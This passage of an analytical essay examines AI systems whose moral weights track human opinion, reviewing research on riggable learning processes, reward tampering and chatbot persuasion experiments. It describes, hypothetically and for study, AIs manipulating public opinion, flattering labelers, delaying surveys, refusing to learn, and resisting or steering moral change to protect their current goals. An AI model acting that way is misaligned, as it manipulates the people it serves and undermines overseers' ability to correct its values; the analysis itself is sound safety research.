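Moral weights allow a similar trick. Suppose people are evenly split over policies X and Y, with half holding theory A and half holding theory B. The AI tosses a coin, then persuades everyone to adopt theory A if it lands heads and theory B if it lands tails. Each theory still has an expected weight of 0.5, but the AI's score rises from 5 to 10. The score would have risen by the same amount, without any harm, if an honest survey had revealed that everyone already agreed. Only an uninfluenceable process prevents the trick while still letting the AI learn.

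A live count of opinion is also riggable, because the expected goal depends on what the AI does. In the drift example, A's expected weight next year is 0.5725 if the AI spends the year arguing for A and 0.5225 if it argues for B. The count remains riggable even if the AI argues for both theories in proportion, because the definition covers everything the AI could do. A strategyproof counting rule does not make the count unriggable.

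The AI may also be able to change the count without changing anyone's mind, by reminding only some people to answer the survey or by choosing policies that help one community grow. The count would be unriggable only if none of the AI's possible actions changed the expected result. An AI that runs a lift might meet this condition, but one that advises the public would not. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process which people can modify while the AI is running will "almost certainly be riggable". They suggest basing the goal on what people would have said if the AI had followed some fixed policy instead.

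### Losing by every theory at once

A riggable process can lead an AI to choose an action that is worse under every goal it might end up with. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, whichever career turns out to be right. Under the banker's goal, asking her is worth 9 and asking the father is worth 10. Under the doctor's goal, asking her is worth 0 and asking him is worth 1. Asking the father is therefore better under both goals. But the child asks the mother, because she will say banker, which gives a reward of 9, while the father will say doctor, which gives a reward of 1.

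Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable process is open to this kind of loss. In a riggable process, at least two acts lead to different expected goals. We can call these goals G and H and give them the following scores.

| | Score by G | Score by H |
|---|---|---|
| First act, after which the goal is G | 1 | −1 |
| Second act, after which the goal is H | 2 | 0 |

The AI chooses the first act because it expects a value of 1 from it, judged by G, and 0 from the second, judged by H. Yet both goals rate the second act higher by 1. The proof shows that one can replace the goals in any riggable process with others that produce this pattern, and that the pattern never occurs in an unriggable process. Whether a particular AI accepts such a loss depends on its goals.

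The AI would accept a campaign that leaves both theories less satisfied if the campaign raised its own score. Suppose the population is evenly split between A and B, and the AI can satisfy A to degree 10 and B to degree 1. Without a campaign, it scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If it moves a tenth of the population from B to A, and the resources this uses up leave each theory satisfied by 0.5 less, it scores 0.6 × 9.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 5.9. People who hold A and people who hold B both have reason to object.

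An AI may also gain by refusing to learn. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple software agents on a version of the career problem, in which an agent moves around a small grid, can visit either parent, and collects money or a stethoscope. In one test, both parents would have said doctor, but until the agent asked, its goal was an even mixture of the two careers. It learned to go straight for the money without asking either parent, which scored 4.9 under the mixed goal but −0.1 under the goal either parent would have given it.

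With live moral weights, the equivalent would be to delay a survey. Suppose A's weight is 0.5, and the AI predicts that the next survey will reduce it to 0.1. By the original scores for A and B, the AI gets 5.5 if it can delay the survey and 1.9 if it can't.

### Scoring by current views or by initial views

Designers might try to solve the problem by choosing more carefully which views to use in the score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model where each of the AI's actions can change both the world and how a person judges it. They suggest that the model could also describe a group's combined preferences. For an AI with distribution-tracking weights, the changing preferences would be the distribution of moral views.

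Write R₀ for the way the person judges things at the start, R₁ for the way she judges them one step later, and so on. Two natural ways to score the AI are:

- by current views: R₀(step 0) + R₁(step 1) + R₂(step 2) + …
- by initial views: R₀(step 0) + R₀(step 1) + R₀(step 2) + …

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, so the AI loses 100 points the first time. But the material turns him into a believer, and he then values each further showing at 100 points. If the designers score the AI by the views he holds at each step and it plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for cases in which a person's outlook can change only once. An AI that is scored this way and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if its average score would be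 higher afterward than it could ever be without the change, because the initial loss happens once and the gain continues.

Scoring the AI by Bob's initial views protects him if he starts out as a sceptic. But if he is already a believer when the designers record his views, the AI's best policy is to keep feeding him conspiracy theories. That policy also includes winning him back if he loses interest, whatever he now says he wants. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because if the AI has kept him a believer, he will say he wants more of the same.

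An AI that follows a person's initial views may even have to change that person's outlook. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will push him to become one. He will then hate that life, but the AI will keep him in it because he originally wanted it.

In the example where A is satisfied to degree 10 and B to degree 1, suppose opinion starts evenly split and the AI can win over 5% of the population each year by arguing for A. If the designers score each year by that year's weights, arguing for A for 20 years brings a total of about 145, compared with 110 if opinion doesn't change. If they score every year by the initial weights, the total is 110 either way, so the AI gains nothing by converting people to A. It may still gain by stopping people from changing their minds for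 other reasons.

### Why an AI may resist moral change

Suppose an AI acts on today's weights and knows that the next survey will replace them. Theory A has a weight of 0.6 and theory B has 0.4, and they again disagree about policies X and Y. The AI chooses X, which is worth 6 by today's weights, while Y is worth 4. It then learns that a new moral argument is spreading and will probably give B a weight of 0.6 within a year. After the next survey, the AI would switch to Y. By today's weights, the switch would lose 2 every year, so the AI has a reason to dispute the argument or interfere with the survey.

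The AI has this reason whether or not the new argument is good. An AI that had absorbed the prejudices of the 1960s could have had a reason to defend them, even if its designers had promised to update its weights as society changed.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows how the incentive depends on the design. In its example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent can visit the user to have the mistake corrected, or change the rewards itself by stepping on two switches. Everitt and colleagues worked out the best behaviour for three designs. The last column gives the counterpart for an AI whose moral weights follow opinion.

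| How the agent plans | What it does in the grid | Counterpart with moral weights |
|---|---|---|
| It counts future rewards by whatever reward function applies at the time | Sets both payments to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds | Moves opinion towards theories that are easy to satisfy, or towards agreement |
| It uses today's reward function and foresees that later changes will alter its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Tries to keep opinion as it is |
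| It uses today's reward function and plans as if that function will always guide it | Neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, and ends up collecting diamonds | Has no interest in its future weights, but may still cause drift |

The third design seems the most suitable for weights meant to follow opinion. The AI accepts each new count without having tried to influence it, but it also does not prepare for changes it could easily have predicted. For example, it might start a twenty-year project and abandon it a year later because its weights have changed.

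The guarantee for this design is also limited because Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. Moral opinions influence what people eat, how they vote and what they give to charity. Suppose an AI gives animal welfare a large weight today and ignores the possibility that its weights will change. It can still reduce animal suffering by persuading people to care about animals, and if it succeeds, the next count will increase the weight of animal welfare. The AI therefore has an incentive to change the opinions that set its weights, even though it isn't trying to change the weights themselves. Designers would have to remove that incentive separately, for instance by giving the AI no credit for results it achieves by changing people's moral views.

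### Short horizons and present training methods

An AI that plans only as far as the next count of people's opinions gains nothing from the weights that follow it, so it has no incentive to run a long campaign to change them. But Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. In their example, clickbait gets a recommender system more clicks at first but reduces users' trust in it. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. Similarly, an AI that needs people's approval this week might flatter their moral opinions and so make them more confident in what they already believe.

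Of the systems now in use, recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over a long period come closest to scoring by current views. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to scoring by a person's final views, because labelers judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by persuading the labeler that its answer is good, through flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out inconvenient facts. This gives it an incentive to influence one person's judgment of one answer, not to shift public opinion before the next survey. But a chatbot that learns to persuade labelers may use the same techniques on the public, which would cause drift.

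An incentive can also take effect when the AI never plans beyond the current conversation. Suppose a developer releases two versions of an AI to similar groups of people, scores each by its own group's latest weights and keeps the better one. One version happens to phrase its answers so that a tenth of its users move from B to A. It scores 6.4 and the other scores 5.5, so the developer keeps the more persuasive version. If the developer repeats the comparison with every new release, each round will favour whichever version moves opinion furthest towards A.

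## How far do conversations with AI shift moral views?

The drift example assumed that an AI persuades 5% of people each year. Nobody has measured that rate for moral theories, but many experiments have tested how far conversations with an AI move people's moral and political views. The shifts range from large to barely detectable, and much of the difference seems to come from whether people have agreed to discuss the subject.

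### Twenty dilemmas with a deontologist or a utilitarian

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could shift people between deontology and utilitarianism, two theories that designers would probably want an AI to give weight to. They instructed one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason from deontological principles and another from utilitarian ones. In the first experiment, 124 people answered the same 20 moral dilemmas three times. They first answered alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, averaging about two and a half exchanges, and then gave their own answer. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again.

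Each dilemma asks whether a harmful act is appropriate. In ten of them the harm leads to a better outcome overall, so the theories conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, and both theories reject it. A method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013 turns the answers into a utilitarian score, U, and a deontological score, D:

U = (share of harms rejected when they don't pay) − (share rejected when they do)

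D = (share rejected when they do pay) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms that don't pay and five of the ten that do has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A person can therefore score high on both. (D has no value when U is 1, so Lyu and colleagues had to exclude five people from their two experiments for giving only utilitarian answers.)

The table shows average scores on a rescaled version of these measures, where people's starting scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8.

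| | Before | Right after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological chatbot: D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological chatbot: U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian chatbot: D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian chatbot: U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised participants' scores for the theory it argued for by about one standard deviation, a very large effect for a persuasion experiment. Scores for the other theory did not change significantly. After two weeks, 72% of the shift towards deontology and 81% of the shift towards utilitarianism remained.

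The main weakness is that people discussed the same dilemmas that were used to measure their views. They may have remembered what they concluded about 20 cases without becoming more deontological or utilitarian in general. The first experiment also had no group that answered without a chatbot, although practice alone can't explain why the two groups moved in different directions.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added such a group and measured support for 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been told to discuss. The shifts in the scores were again large. The deontological chatbot also seems to have made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies, by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The policies ranged from abortion rights and compulsory vaccination to the death penalty and the torture of terrorists, so this was not a move to the left or right. Lyu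 and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of duties see a new policy as an act that might be wrong, and prefer to leave things as they are. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect, perhaps because people who care about consequences still disagree about what they will be.

The policy results are weaker evidence than the scores. They are indirect estimates that combine the chatbot's effect on D with the link between D and people's policy views. Some of that link may reflect differences that existed between people before they used the chatbot.

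### Single judgments and single pieces of advice

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. For four of the acts, each participant talked with a chatbot that tried to change their rating. For four others, they talked with a chatbot about something else. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

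When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the acts in the other conversations hardly changed. The differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening over time. Only 47 people returned for the third rating, and the figures for strictness come from 26 of them.

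Some of the change may be regression to the mean, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle. People who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, whatever happens in between. The comparison ratings started near the middle, so they would not show this effect. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this out, but having the chatbot push some ratings away from the middle would have been a cleaner test.

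Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, because someone can notice an attempt to persuade them and still find it no more convincing than small talk. The changes also didn't carry over consistently to how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer, so even closely related moral views may not change together.

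People may also follow an AI's moral advice without being convinced by its reasons. In experiments on everyday dilemmas, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but changed their judgments just as much after advice from a language model. The model's past performance made no difference. Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice without reasons, although obviously absurd reasons may have made them less likely to follow the advice.

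Someone who defers in this way may change her answer to one dilemma without changing her moral theory. But the AI's weights will still change if designers infer people's theories from their answers to examples, as Martinho and colleagues inferred commuters' priorities from their choices between policies.

### Political persuasion in paid conversations

Experiments on political views are much larger, use newer models and sometimes follow people for months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The table shows the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people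 who chatted about something non-political.

| Persuader | Shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13–14 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Of the people who at first opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human.

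The AI's advantage came from speed. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

*Just the Facts* (2026) supports the same explanation. In its experiments, an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. The AI lost much of its effect only when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. It still reduced belief by about 12 points when they dropped the instruction to persuade and let it simply provide facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory, as well as lower it, among 3,996 Americans who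 were unsure about it. Later corrections reversed the rise, and telling the AI to say only accurate things made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

The evidence is mixed on whether warning people that an AI will try to persuade them makes it less persuasive. *Just the Facts* found no detectable difference. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a warning reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated two points or more on each. Participants in that experiment also saw the chatbot's exact instructions, which may have made its intentions harder to ignore.

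Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment before the 2024 US election in which a six-minute conversation shifted support for a candidate by nearly four points, and about a third of that shift remained weeks later. The two-week results on moral views don't show whether those shifts would last longer.

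### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

In all these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation on a subject the researchers chose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

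The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about four points. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that margin, but the true effect of the hidden arguments on that question could easily be zero or several times the estimate.

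Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. But the two groups differed in more than secrecy. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may hardly mention economic policy, so the covert chatbot would have had few chances to argue. Everyone in the open conversation got a full set of arguments, and that conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

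Secrecy may not be much of an obstacle to persuasion. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book with the help of either a search engine or an AI. They did not know that the AI was promoting some of the books. It redirected many people's choices, and few noticed. These people were already using the AI for help with the decision it was trying to influence.

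The difficulty of getting attention also explains why political campaigns have had so little success with AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) points out that people must receive a message as well as accept it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He contrasts this difficulty with an experiment in Britain in which more than 42,000 people were paid to talk with chatbots, and their views moved by about 10 points out of 100.

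In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) goes further, saying that laboratory results do not carry over to the real world. His best evidence comes from a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about two or three people for every 1,000 contacted. He also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. That tells us little about conversations, since people can't converse with an advertisement and many other things affect an election. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

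An AI whose moral weights track the distribution of human views might be much better placed than a campaign to shift those views. If it is a general assistant, people already come to it and often ask for its advice, so it would not need to get them to open a text message from a stranger. It would still have to wait for them to raise a question with moral content.

### Are moral theories like economic policy?

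Moral views might be harder to change than views about economic policy. Lyu and colleagues cite research showing that people resist arguments against their core values, especially if they suspect a hidden motive. Much of the persuasion in political conversations also seems to come from facts, and moral disagreements can persist when people agree on the facts. An AI might have fewer relevant facts to offer when arguing for deontology than when arguing about a tax.

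On the other hand, most people have never had to choose between deontology and utilitarianism. They may hold firm views about abortion or lying but have only a vague idea of which theory they accept, and a vague view could be easy to change. GPT-4o shifted people's scores without being told to discuss any policy, and in the experiments on moral advice, people changed their judgments even when the AI gave no reasons. In both cases, however, the researchers chose the topic.

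Moral questions also come up in a wider range of conversations than any single economic policy. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague, what to feed her family or how to divide an inheritance gives the AI a chance to favour one moral theory without either of them mentioning it. If Kalla's result mostly reflects how much exposure people had, eight weeks of moral advice could have a larger effect than eight weeks of occasional remarks about the economy. Kalla's estimate is still the best available for covert influence in everyday use, and anyone who expects a much larger effect on moral views needs evidence that people have such conversations often enough to produce it.

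### What one point and 21 points would do to the weights

Suppose 48% of people hold theory A and 52% hold theory B, and an AI argues for A. Kalla's AI always argued against a person's existing view, so his shifts of 1 and 21 points may apply only to the 52% who start out with B. In that case the larger shift adds 0.52 × 21, or about 11 points, to A's share. The simplest calculation, which applies the shift to everyone, adds the full 21.

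| | No persuasion | Hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's weight if the shift applies to everyone | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| A's weight if it applies only to people who hold B | 0.48 | 0.485 | 0.59 |
| A's weight if the majority's theory gets all the weight | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under a majority rule, the hidden arguments don't change the outcome here, but the open conversation gives A all the weight. If A had started at 49.6%, the hidden arguments would also have given it a majority, even if they moved only people who held B.

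With proportional weights, the result depends on the relative size of the two theories' stakes. At a weight of 0.48, A prevails over B only if its stake is more than 1.08 times B's. At 0.485, the threshold is 1.06, so the hidden arguments would reverse only the few decisions where the ratio of stakes falls between those two figures. After the open conversation, the threshold is only 0.70, so many more decisions would change. If the two theories always had equal stakes, proportional weights would produce the same decisions as the majority rule.

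Small shifts could add up. If the hidden arguments won over 1% of B's remaining supporters every eight weeks and nobody changed back, A would have a majority after 32 weeks, and about 6% of B's original supporters would switch within a year, close to the 5% a year in the drift example. This calculation assumes that the one-point estimate is accurate, that each new round works as well as the first and that the effects last. Kalla's experiment could not establish any of these.

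If the 21-point shift faded as much as the AI's effect did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about three points would be left after ten months. A's share would then be 49.6% instead of 59%, again assuming that only B's supporters had moved. With fading like this, anyone who wanted to influence the weights would do best to hold the conversations just before the survey.

Changing real opinions is expensive for an outsider. Simon cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people. At that price, persuading 1% of a country's 50 million adults would cost $24–38 million. In the earlier example, false respondents shifted the average of a 1,000-person survey by three points for about $330, so an outsider who could get them past the checks would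 have little reason to persuade anyone. An AI that already talks with most of the population would not have to pay to reach people.

### What nobody has measured

No experiment has followed many people through years of ordinary use of an AI whose moral weights respond to their opinions. In the experiments so far, researchers fixed the AI's side in advance, so it did not argue harder for a theory as more people adopted it. They also haven't asked people, before and after long-term use, which theory they hold or how much weight each theory should have. Scores on 20 dilemmas and ratings of a manager's favouritism are only rough substitutes for those answers.

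Participants also returned to friends, families and news sources that the experiment had not affected. If most of a country used the same AI, their friends would have heard the same arguments. People might then reinforce each other's views, as the simulated users did in the work by Qiu and colleagues, or they might notice the pattern and push back. Competing AIs could offset each other's influence if they took different sides, but Taubenfeld and colleagues found that different companies' models mostly gave the same advice. The models may also not be equally persuasive. Of those Chen and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

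Shifts too small to notice could still affect the weights. A simple experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to reliably detect a one-percentage-point change on a yes-or-no question. An experiment on the full feedback loop would be harder, because people influence their neighbours and the weights depend on everyone's answers. Researchers would have to assign whole towns or countries to different AIs and keep them apart for years. Developers usually release a new model to all their users at about the same time, which leaves no unaffected population for comparison.

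## Does treating opinion as evidence protect an AI's weights?

Belief-grounded weights express how likely each theory is to be true. An AI can still use people's opinions to set them by treating the opinions as testimony, much as a doctor who can't examine a patient relies on colleagues who have. An opinion then matters only as evidence about which theory is true. This ought to protect the weights, because an opinion that someone faked, or that the AI itself planted, is poor evidence about morality.

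Testimony is useful only if people are more likely to accept a theory when it is true. Robinson doubts that they are. She suggests that finding the correct moral theory may be like finding the correct theory of physics, where a popular vote would produce an inaccurate "folk physics". If people do no better than chance, the AI should ignore their opinions, and nobody can gain by changing or faking them. The problem is harder if people do somewhat better than chance.

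### Ten people and two converts

Suppose that either theory A or theory B is true, and an AI starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. Ten people judge the question independently, and each has a 0.6 chance of choosing the true theory. The AI uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences given evidence. It multiplies the odds on A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for each person who chooses A, and divides them by 1.5 for each person who chooses B. The ten people split 5–5, so the credence stays at 0.5.

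The AI then argues for A and converts two of B's five supporters, which makes the split 7–3.

| What the AI does | Opinions it uses (A–B) | Odds on A | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts heads | 7–3 | – | 0.70 |
| Treats the new split as evidence | 7–3 | 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 | 0.84 |
| Drops the two converts | 5–3 | 1.5² ≈ 2.3 | 0.69 |
| Uses everyone's original view | 5–5 | 1 | 0.50 |

A's weight should still be 0.50, because the AI would have converted the same two people whichever theory was true. Treating the new split as evidence gives a worse result than counting supporters. Dropping the converts also favors A, because both had disagreed with A, so dropping them discards two pieces of evidence for B. If the AI had converted all five of B's supporters and then dropped them, A's weight would have risen to 0.88.

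An AI with no record of the original views can still get close to the right answer if it knows how persuasive it is. Suppose all ten people heard its arguments, which convert 40% of those who hold B. Each person then ends up holding A with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 if A is true, and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 if B is true. Each opinion for A therefore multiplies the odds on A by only 0.76/0.64, or about 1.19. Each opinion for B still divides them by 1.5, since anyone who still holds B must have held it from the start. The 7–3 split then gives a credence of 0.50.

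This correction is sensitive to mistakes. The AI arrives at 0.66 if it thinks it converts only 20% of B's supporters, and at 0.29 if it thinks it converts 80%. Nobody has measured the true conversion rate for moral theories in everyday use.

The example also assumes that the AI's arguments are equally persuasive whether or not A is true. If true theories were easier to argue for, each conversion would be some evidence for A. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so an AI should learn very little from winning an argument. If the AI had good reasons for A, its credence should have reflected them before it spoke.

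### Why a coherent AI cannot plan its own change of mind

An AI that counts heads can plan to raise A's weight by persuading people. An AI that updates correctly cannot, because of a simple fact about probability. Suppose it is about to ask one more person which theory is true. Then

P(A) = P(A | she says A) × P(she says A) + P(A | she says B) × P(she says B)

The left side is the AI's present credence, and the right side is the average of its possible later credences. Yudkowsky (2007) named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and concluded that no plan can, on average, raise someone's confidence in a fixed claim. The table applies the rule to an AI with a credence of 0.5 and a person who is right 60% of the time.

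| Before asking, the AI | Chance she says A | Credence if she says A | Credence if she says B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Argues for A, with a 40% chance of converting her if she holds B | 70% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Makes sure that she says A | 100% | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

Persuasion makes the answer "A" more likely and less informative, and the two effects cancel exactly. It also deprives the AI of evidence, and in the last row the AI learns nothing. An AI that wants to act on the true theory therefore has a reason to hear people's judgments before it tries to influence them.

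Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The court took a bad life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. An AI would make the same mistake if it treated agreement with A as moral insight and disagreement as prejudice.

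The rule also removes the motive to delay a survey that the AI expects to lower A's weight. An AI that treats the answers as evidence gains nothing by waiting, because once it is sure what they will be, it adjusts its weights just as it would on hearing them. Armstrong's *Cake, or death!* (2012) traces the motive to a flaw in how an agent learns. The agent's credences change when it hears an answer, but not when it already knows what the answer would be.

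Stable expected weights are not enough, since the AI that tossed a coin and then converted everyone to one theory also kept them stable. Armstrong's *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (2016) gives a cruder version, a robot that randomly rewires people to answer one way or the other. The AI may benefit from doing this if people's answers determine its goal, but rewired answers are useless to it if answers are only evidence about a fact it cannot alter. This is why Armstrong and colleagues compare an uninfluenceable process, which depends only on such facts, to Bayesian updating.

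The protection therefore works only if the moral truth doesn't change while the AI talks to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), this doesn't require moral facts that exist independently of human beings. A society could construct its own moral standards, as long as it did so before the decision. But if people's present attitudes help make a theory true, an AI that changes those attitudes may also change the truth, and could then be right to change its credences too.

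Other people can expect to move the AI's credence despite conservation of expected evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) showed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, roughly, when two people start with different credences, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to her own view. Suppose Lena's credence in A is 0.8 and the AI's is 0.5. If the AI consults a judge who is right 60% of the time, Lena expects its credence to rise to 0.51 on average. If the judge is right 90% of the time, she expects it to rise to 0.69. She therefore has a reason to help the AI find good evidence, which is a better incentive than the mean rule gives her. She may still hold back evidence that turns out to favour B.

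### What a thousand opinions are worth

The best-known argument for trusting the opinion of a large group is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are equally reliable, each is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

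An AI that wrongly treated people's opinions as independent evidence would be far easier to manipulate than one that set its weights by the share of people holding each view. Suppose 1,000 real people split evenly between A and B, and someone adds the 53 false respondents from the earlier survey example, all in favour of A. Counting shares raises A's weight from 0.50 to 0.525. If the AI instead multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.5 for each false respondent, the odds reach about two billion to one.

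Secret ballots don't make opinions independent, since people who never speak to one another may still have read the same books. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) give the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. If the hair has misled the first ten jurors, it will probably mislead the eleventh too. Dietrich and List proved that when jurors share the same evidence, the majority's chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading as jurors are added, but never exceeds it.

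Suppose everyone relies on the same writings about A and B, which point to the true theory with probability 0.7, and each person interprets them correctly with probability 0.75. Each person is still right 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), but a large number of people now adds much less evidence.

| Opinions | Credence in A if people judge independently | Credence in A if they share the same evidence |
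|---|---|---|
| One person chooses A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7 of 10 choose A | 0.84 | just under 0.70 |
| 700 of 1,000 choose A | almost 1 | 0.70 |

The thousand people's opinions together provide no more evidence than the opinion of one person who interprets the writings perfectly. If the people all repeated one teacher who is right 60% of the time, their opinions would provide only as much evidence as the teacher's, and the credence would stay at 0.60. Growing a movement by repeating the same message, creating a batch of false accounts or making a billion identical copies of a digital mind therefore gains little influence over an AI that recognises that the resulting opinions share an origin.

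Partial dependence also matters a great deal. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI systems that judge the work of other AI systems. The errors of ten such judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for the effective number of judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

If people's moral errors were equally correlated, the opinions of a thousand people would provide less evidence than those of five people whose errors were independent. The formula is only a rough guide, because Hossain and colleagues also found that errors shared by most judges affect a consensus differently from errors confined to a smaller group.

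An AI that talks with most of the population becomes a shared influence on their opinions, even if it never argues for a moral theory. Its examples and choice of facts may improve each person's judgment, as good discussion often does. But they also make people's opinions less independent, so the AI can learn less from combining them.

### Reports from people with something to gain

The arithmetic for converts also works for liars. Suppose a share *f* of a group will report A whatever they believe, and the rest answer honestly and are right 60% of the time. A report in favour of A multiplies the odds by

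(0.6 + 0.4*f*) / (0.4 + 0.6*f*)

| Share who always report A | Odds on A multiply by | Credence after one report for A | Reports needed to match one trusted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 0.53 | about 3 |
| 90% | 1.02 | 0.51 | about 19 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | no number is enough |

As suspicion grows, a report for A moves the credence less, so people gain less by lying. But the AI can't tell which members are honest, so it discounts every report for A equally. When suspicion reaches 90%, an honest member who has thought carefully about A has almost no influence. A member who reports B still has full influence, since nobody in the group would lie in that direction.

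An AI that discounts suspicious reports can also be manipulated by forgeries that are meant to be caught. B's supporters could submit clumsy false reports in favour of A, hoping that the AI will detect them and distrust A's real supporters. This would backfire under a head count, where false reports for A always help A. If ten people split 7–3 for A and the AI trusts them all, its credence in A is 0.84. If it comes to believe that half of all respondents would report A regardless of their real views, its credence based on the same ten reports is 0.43.

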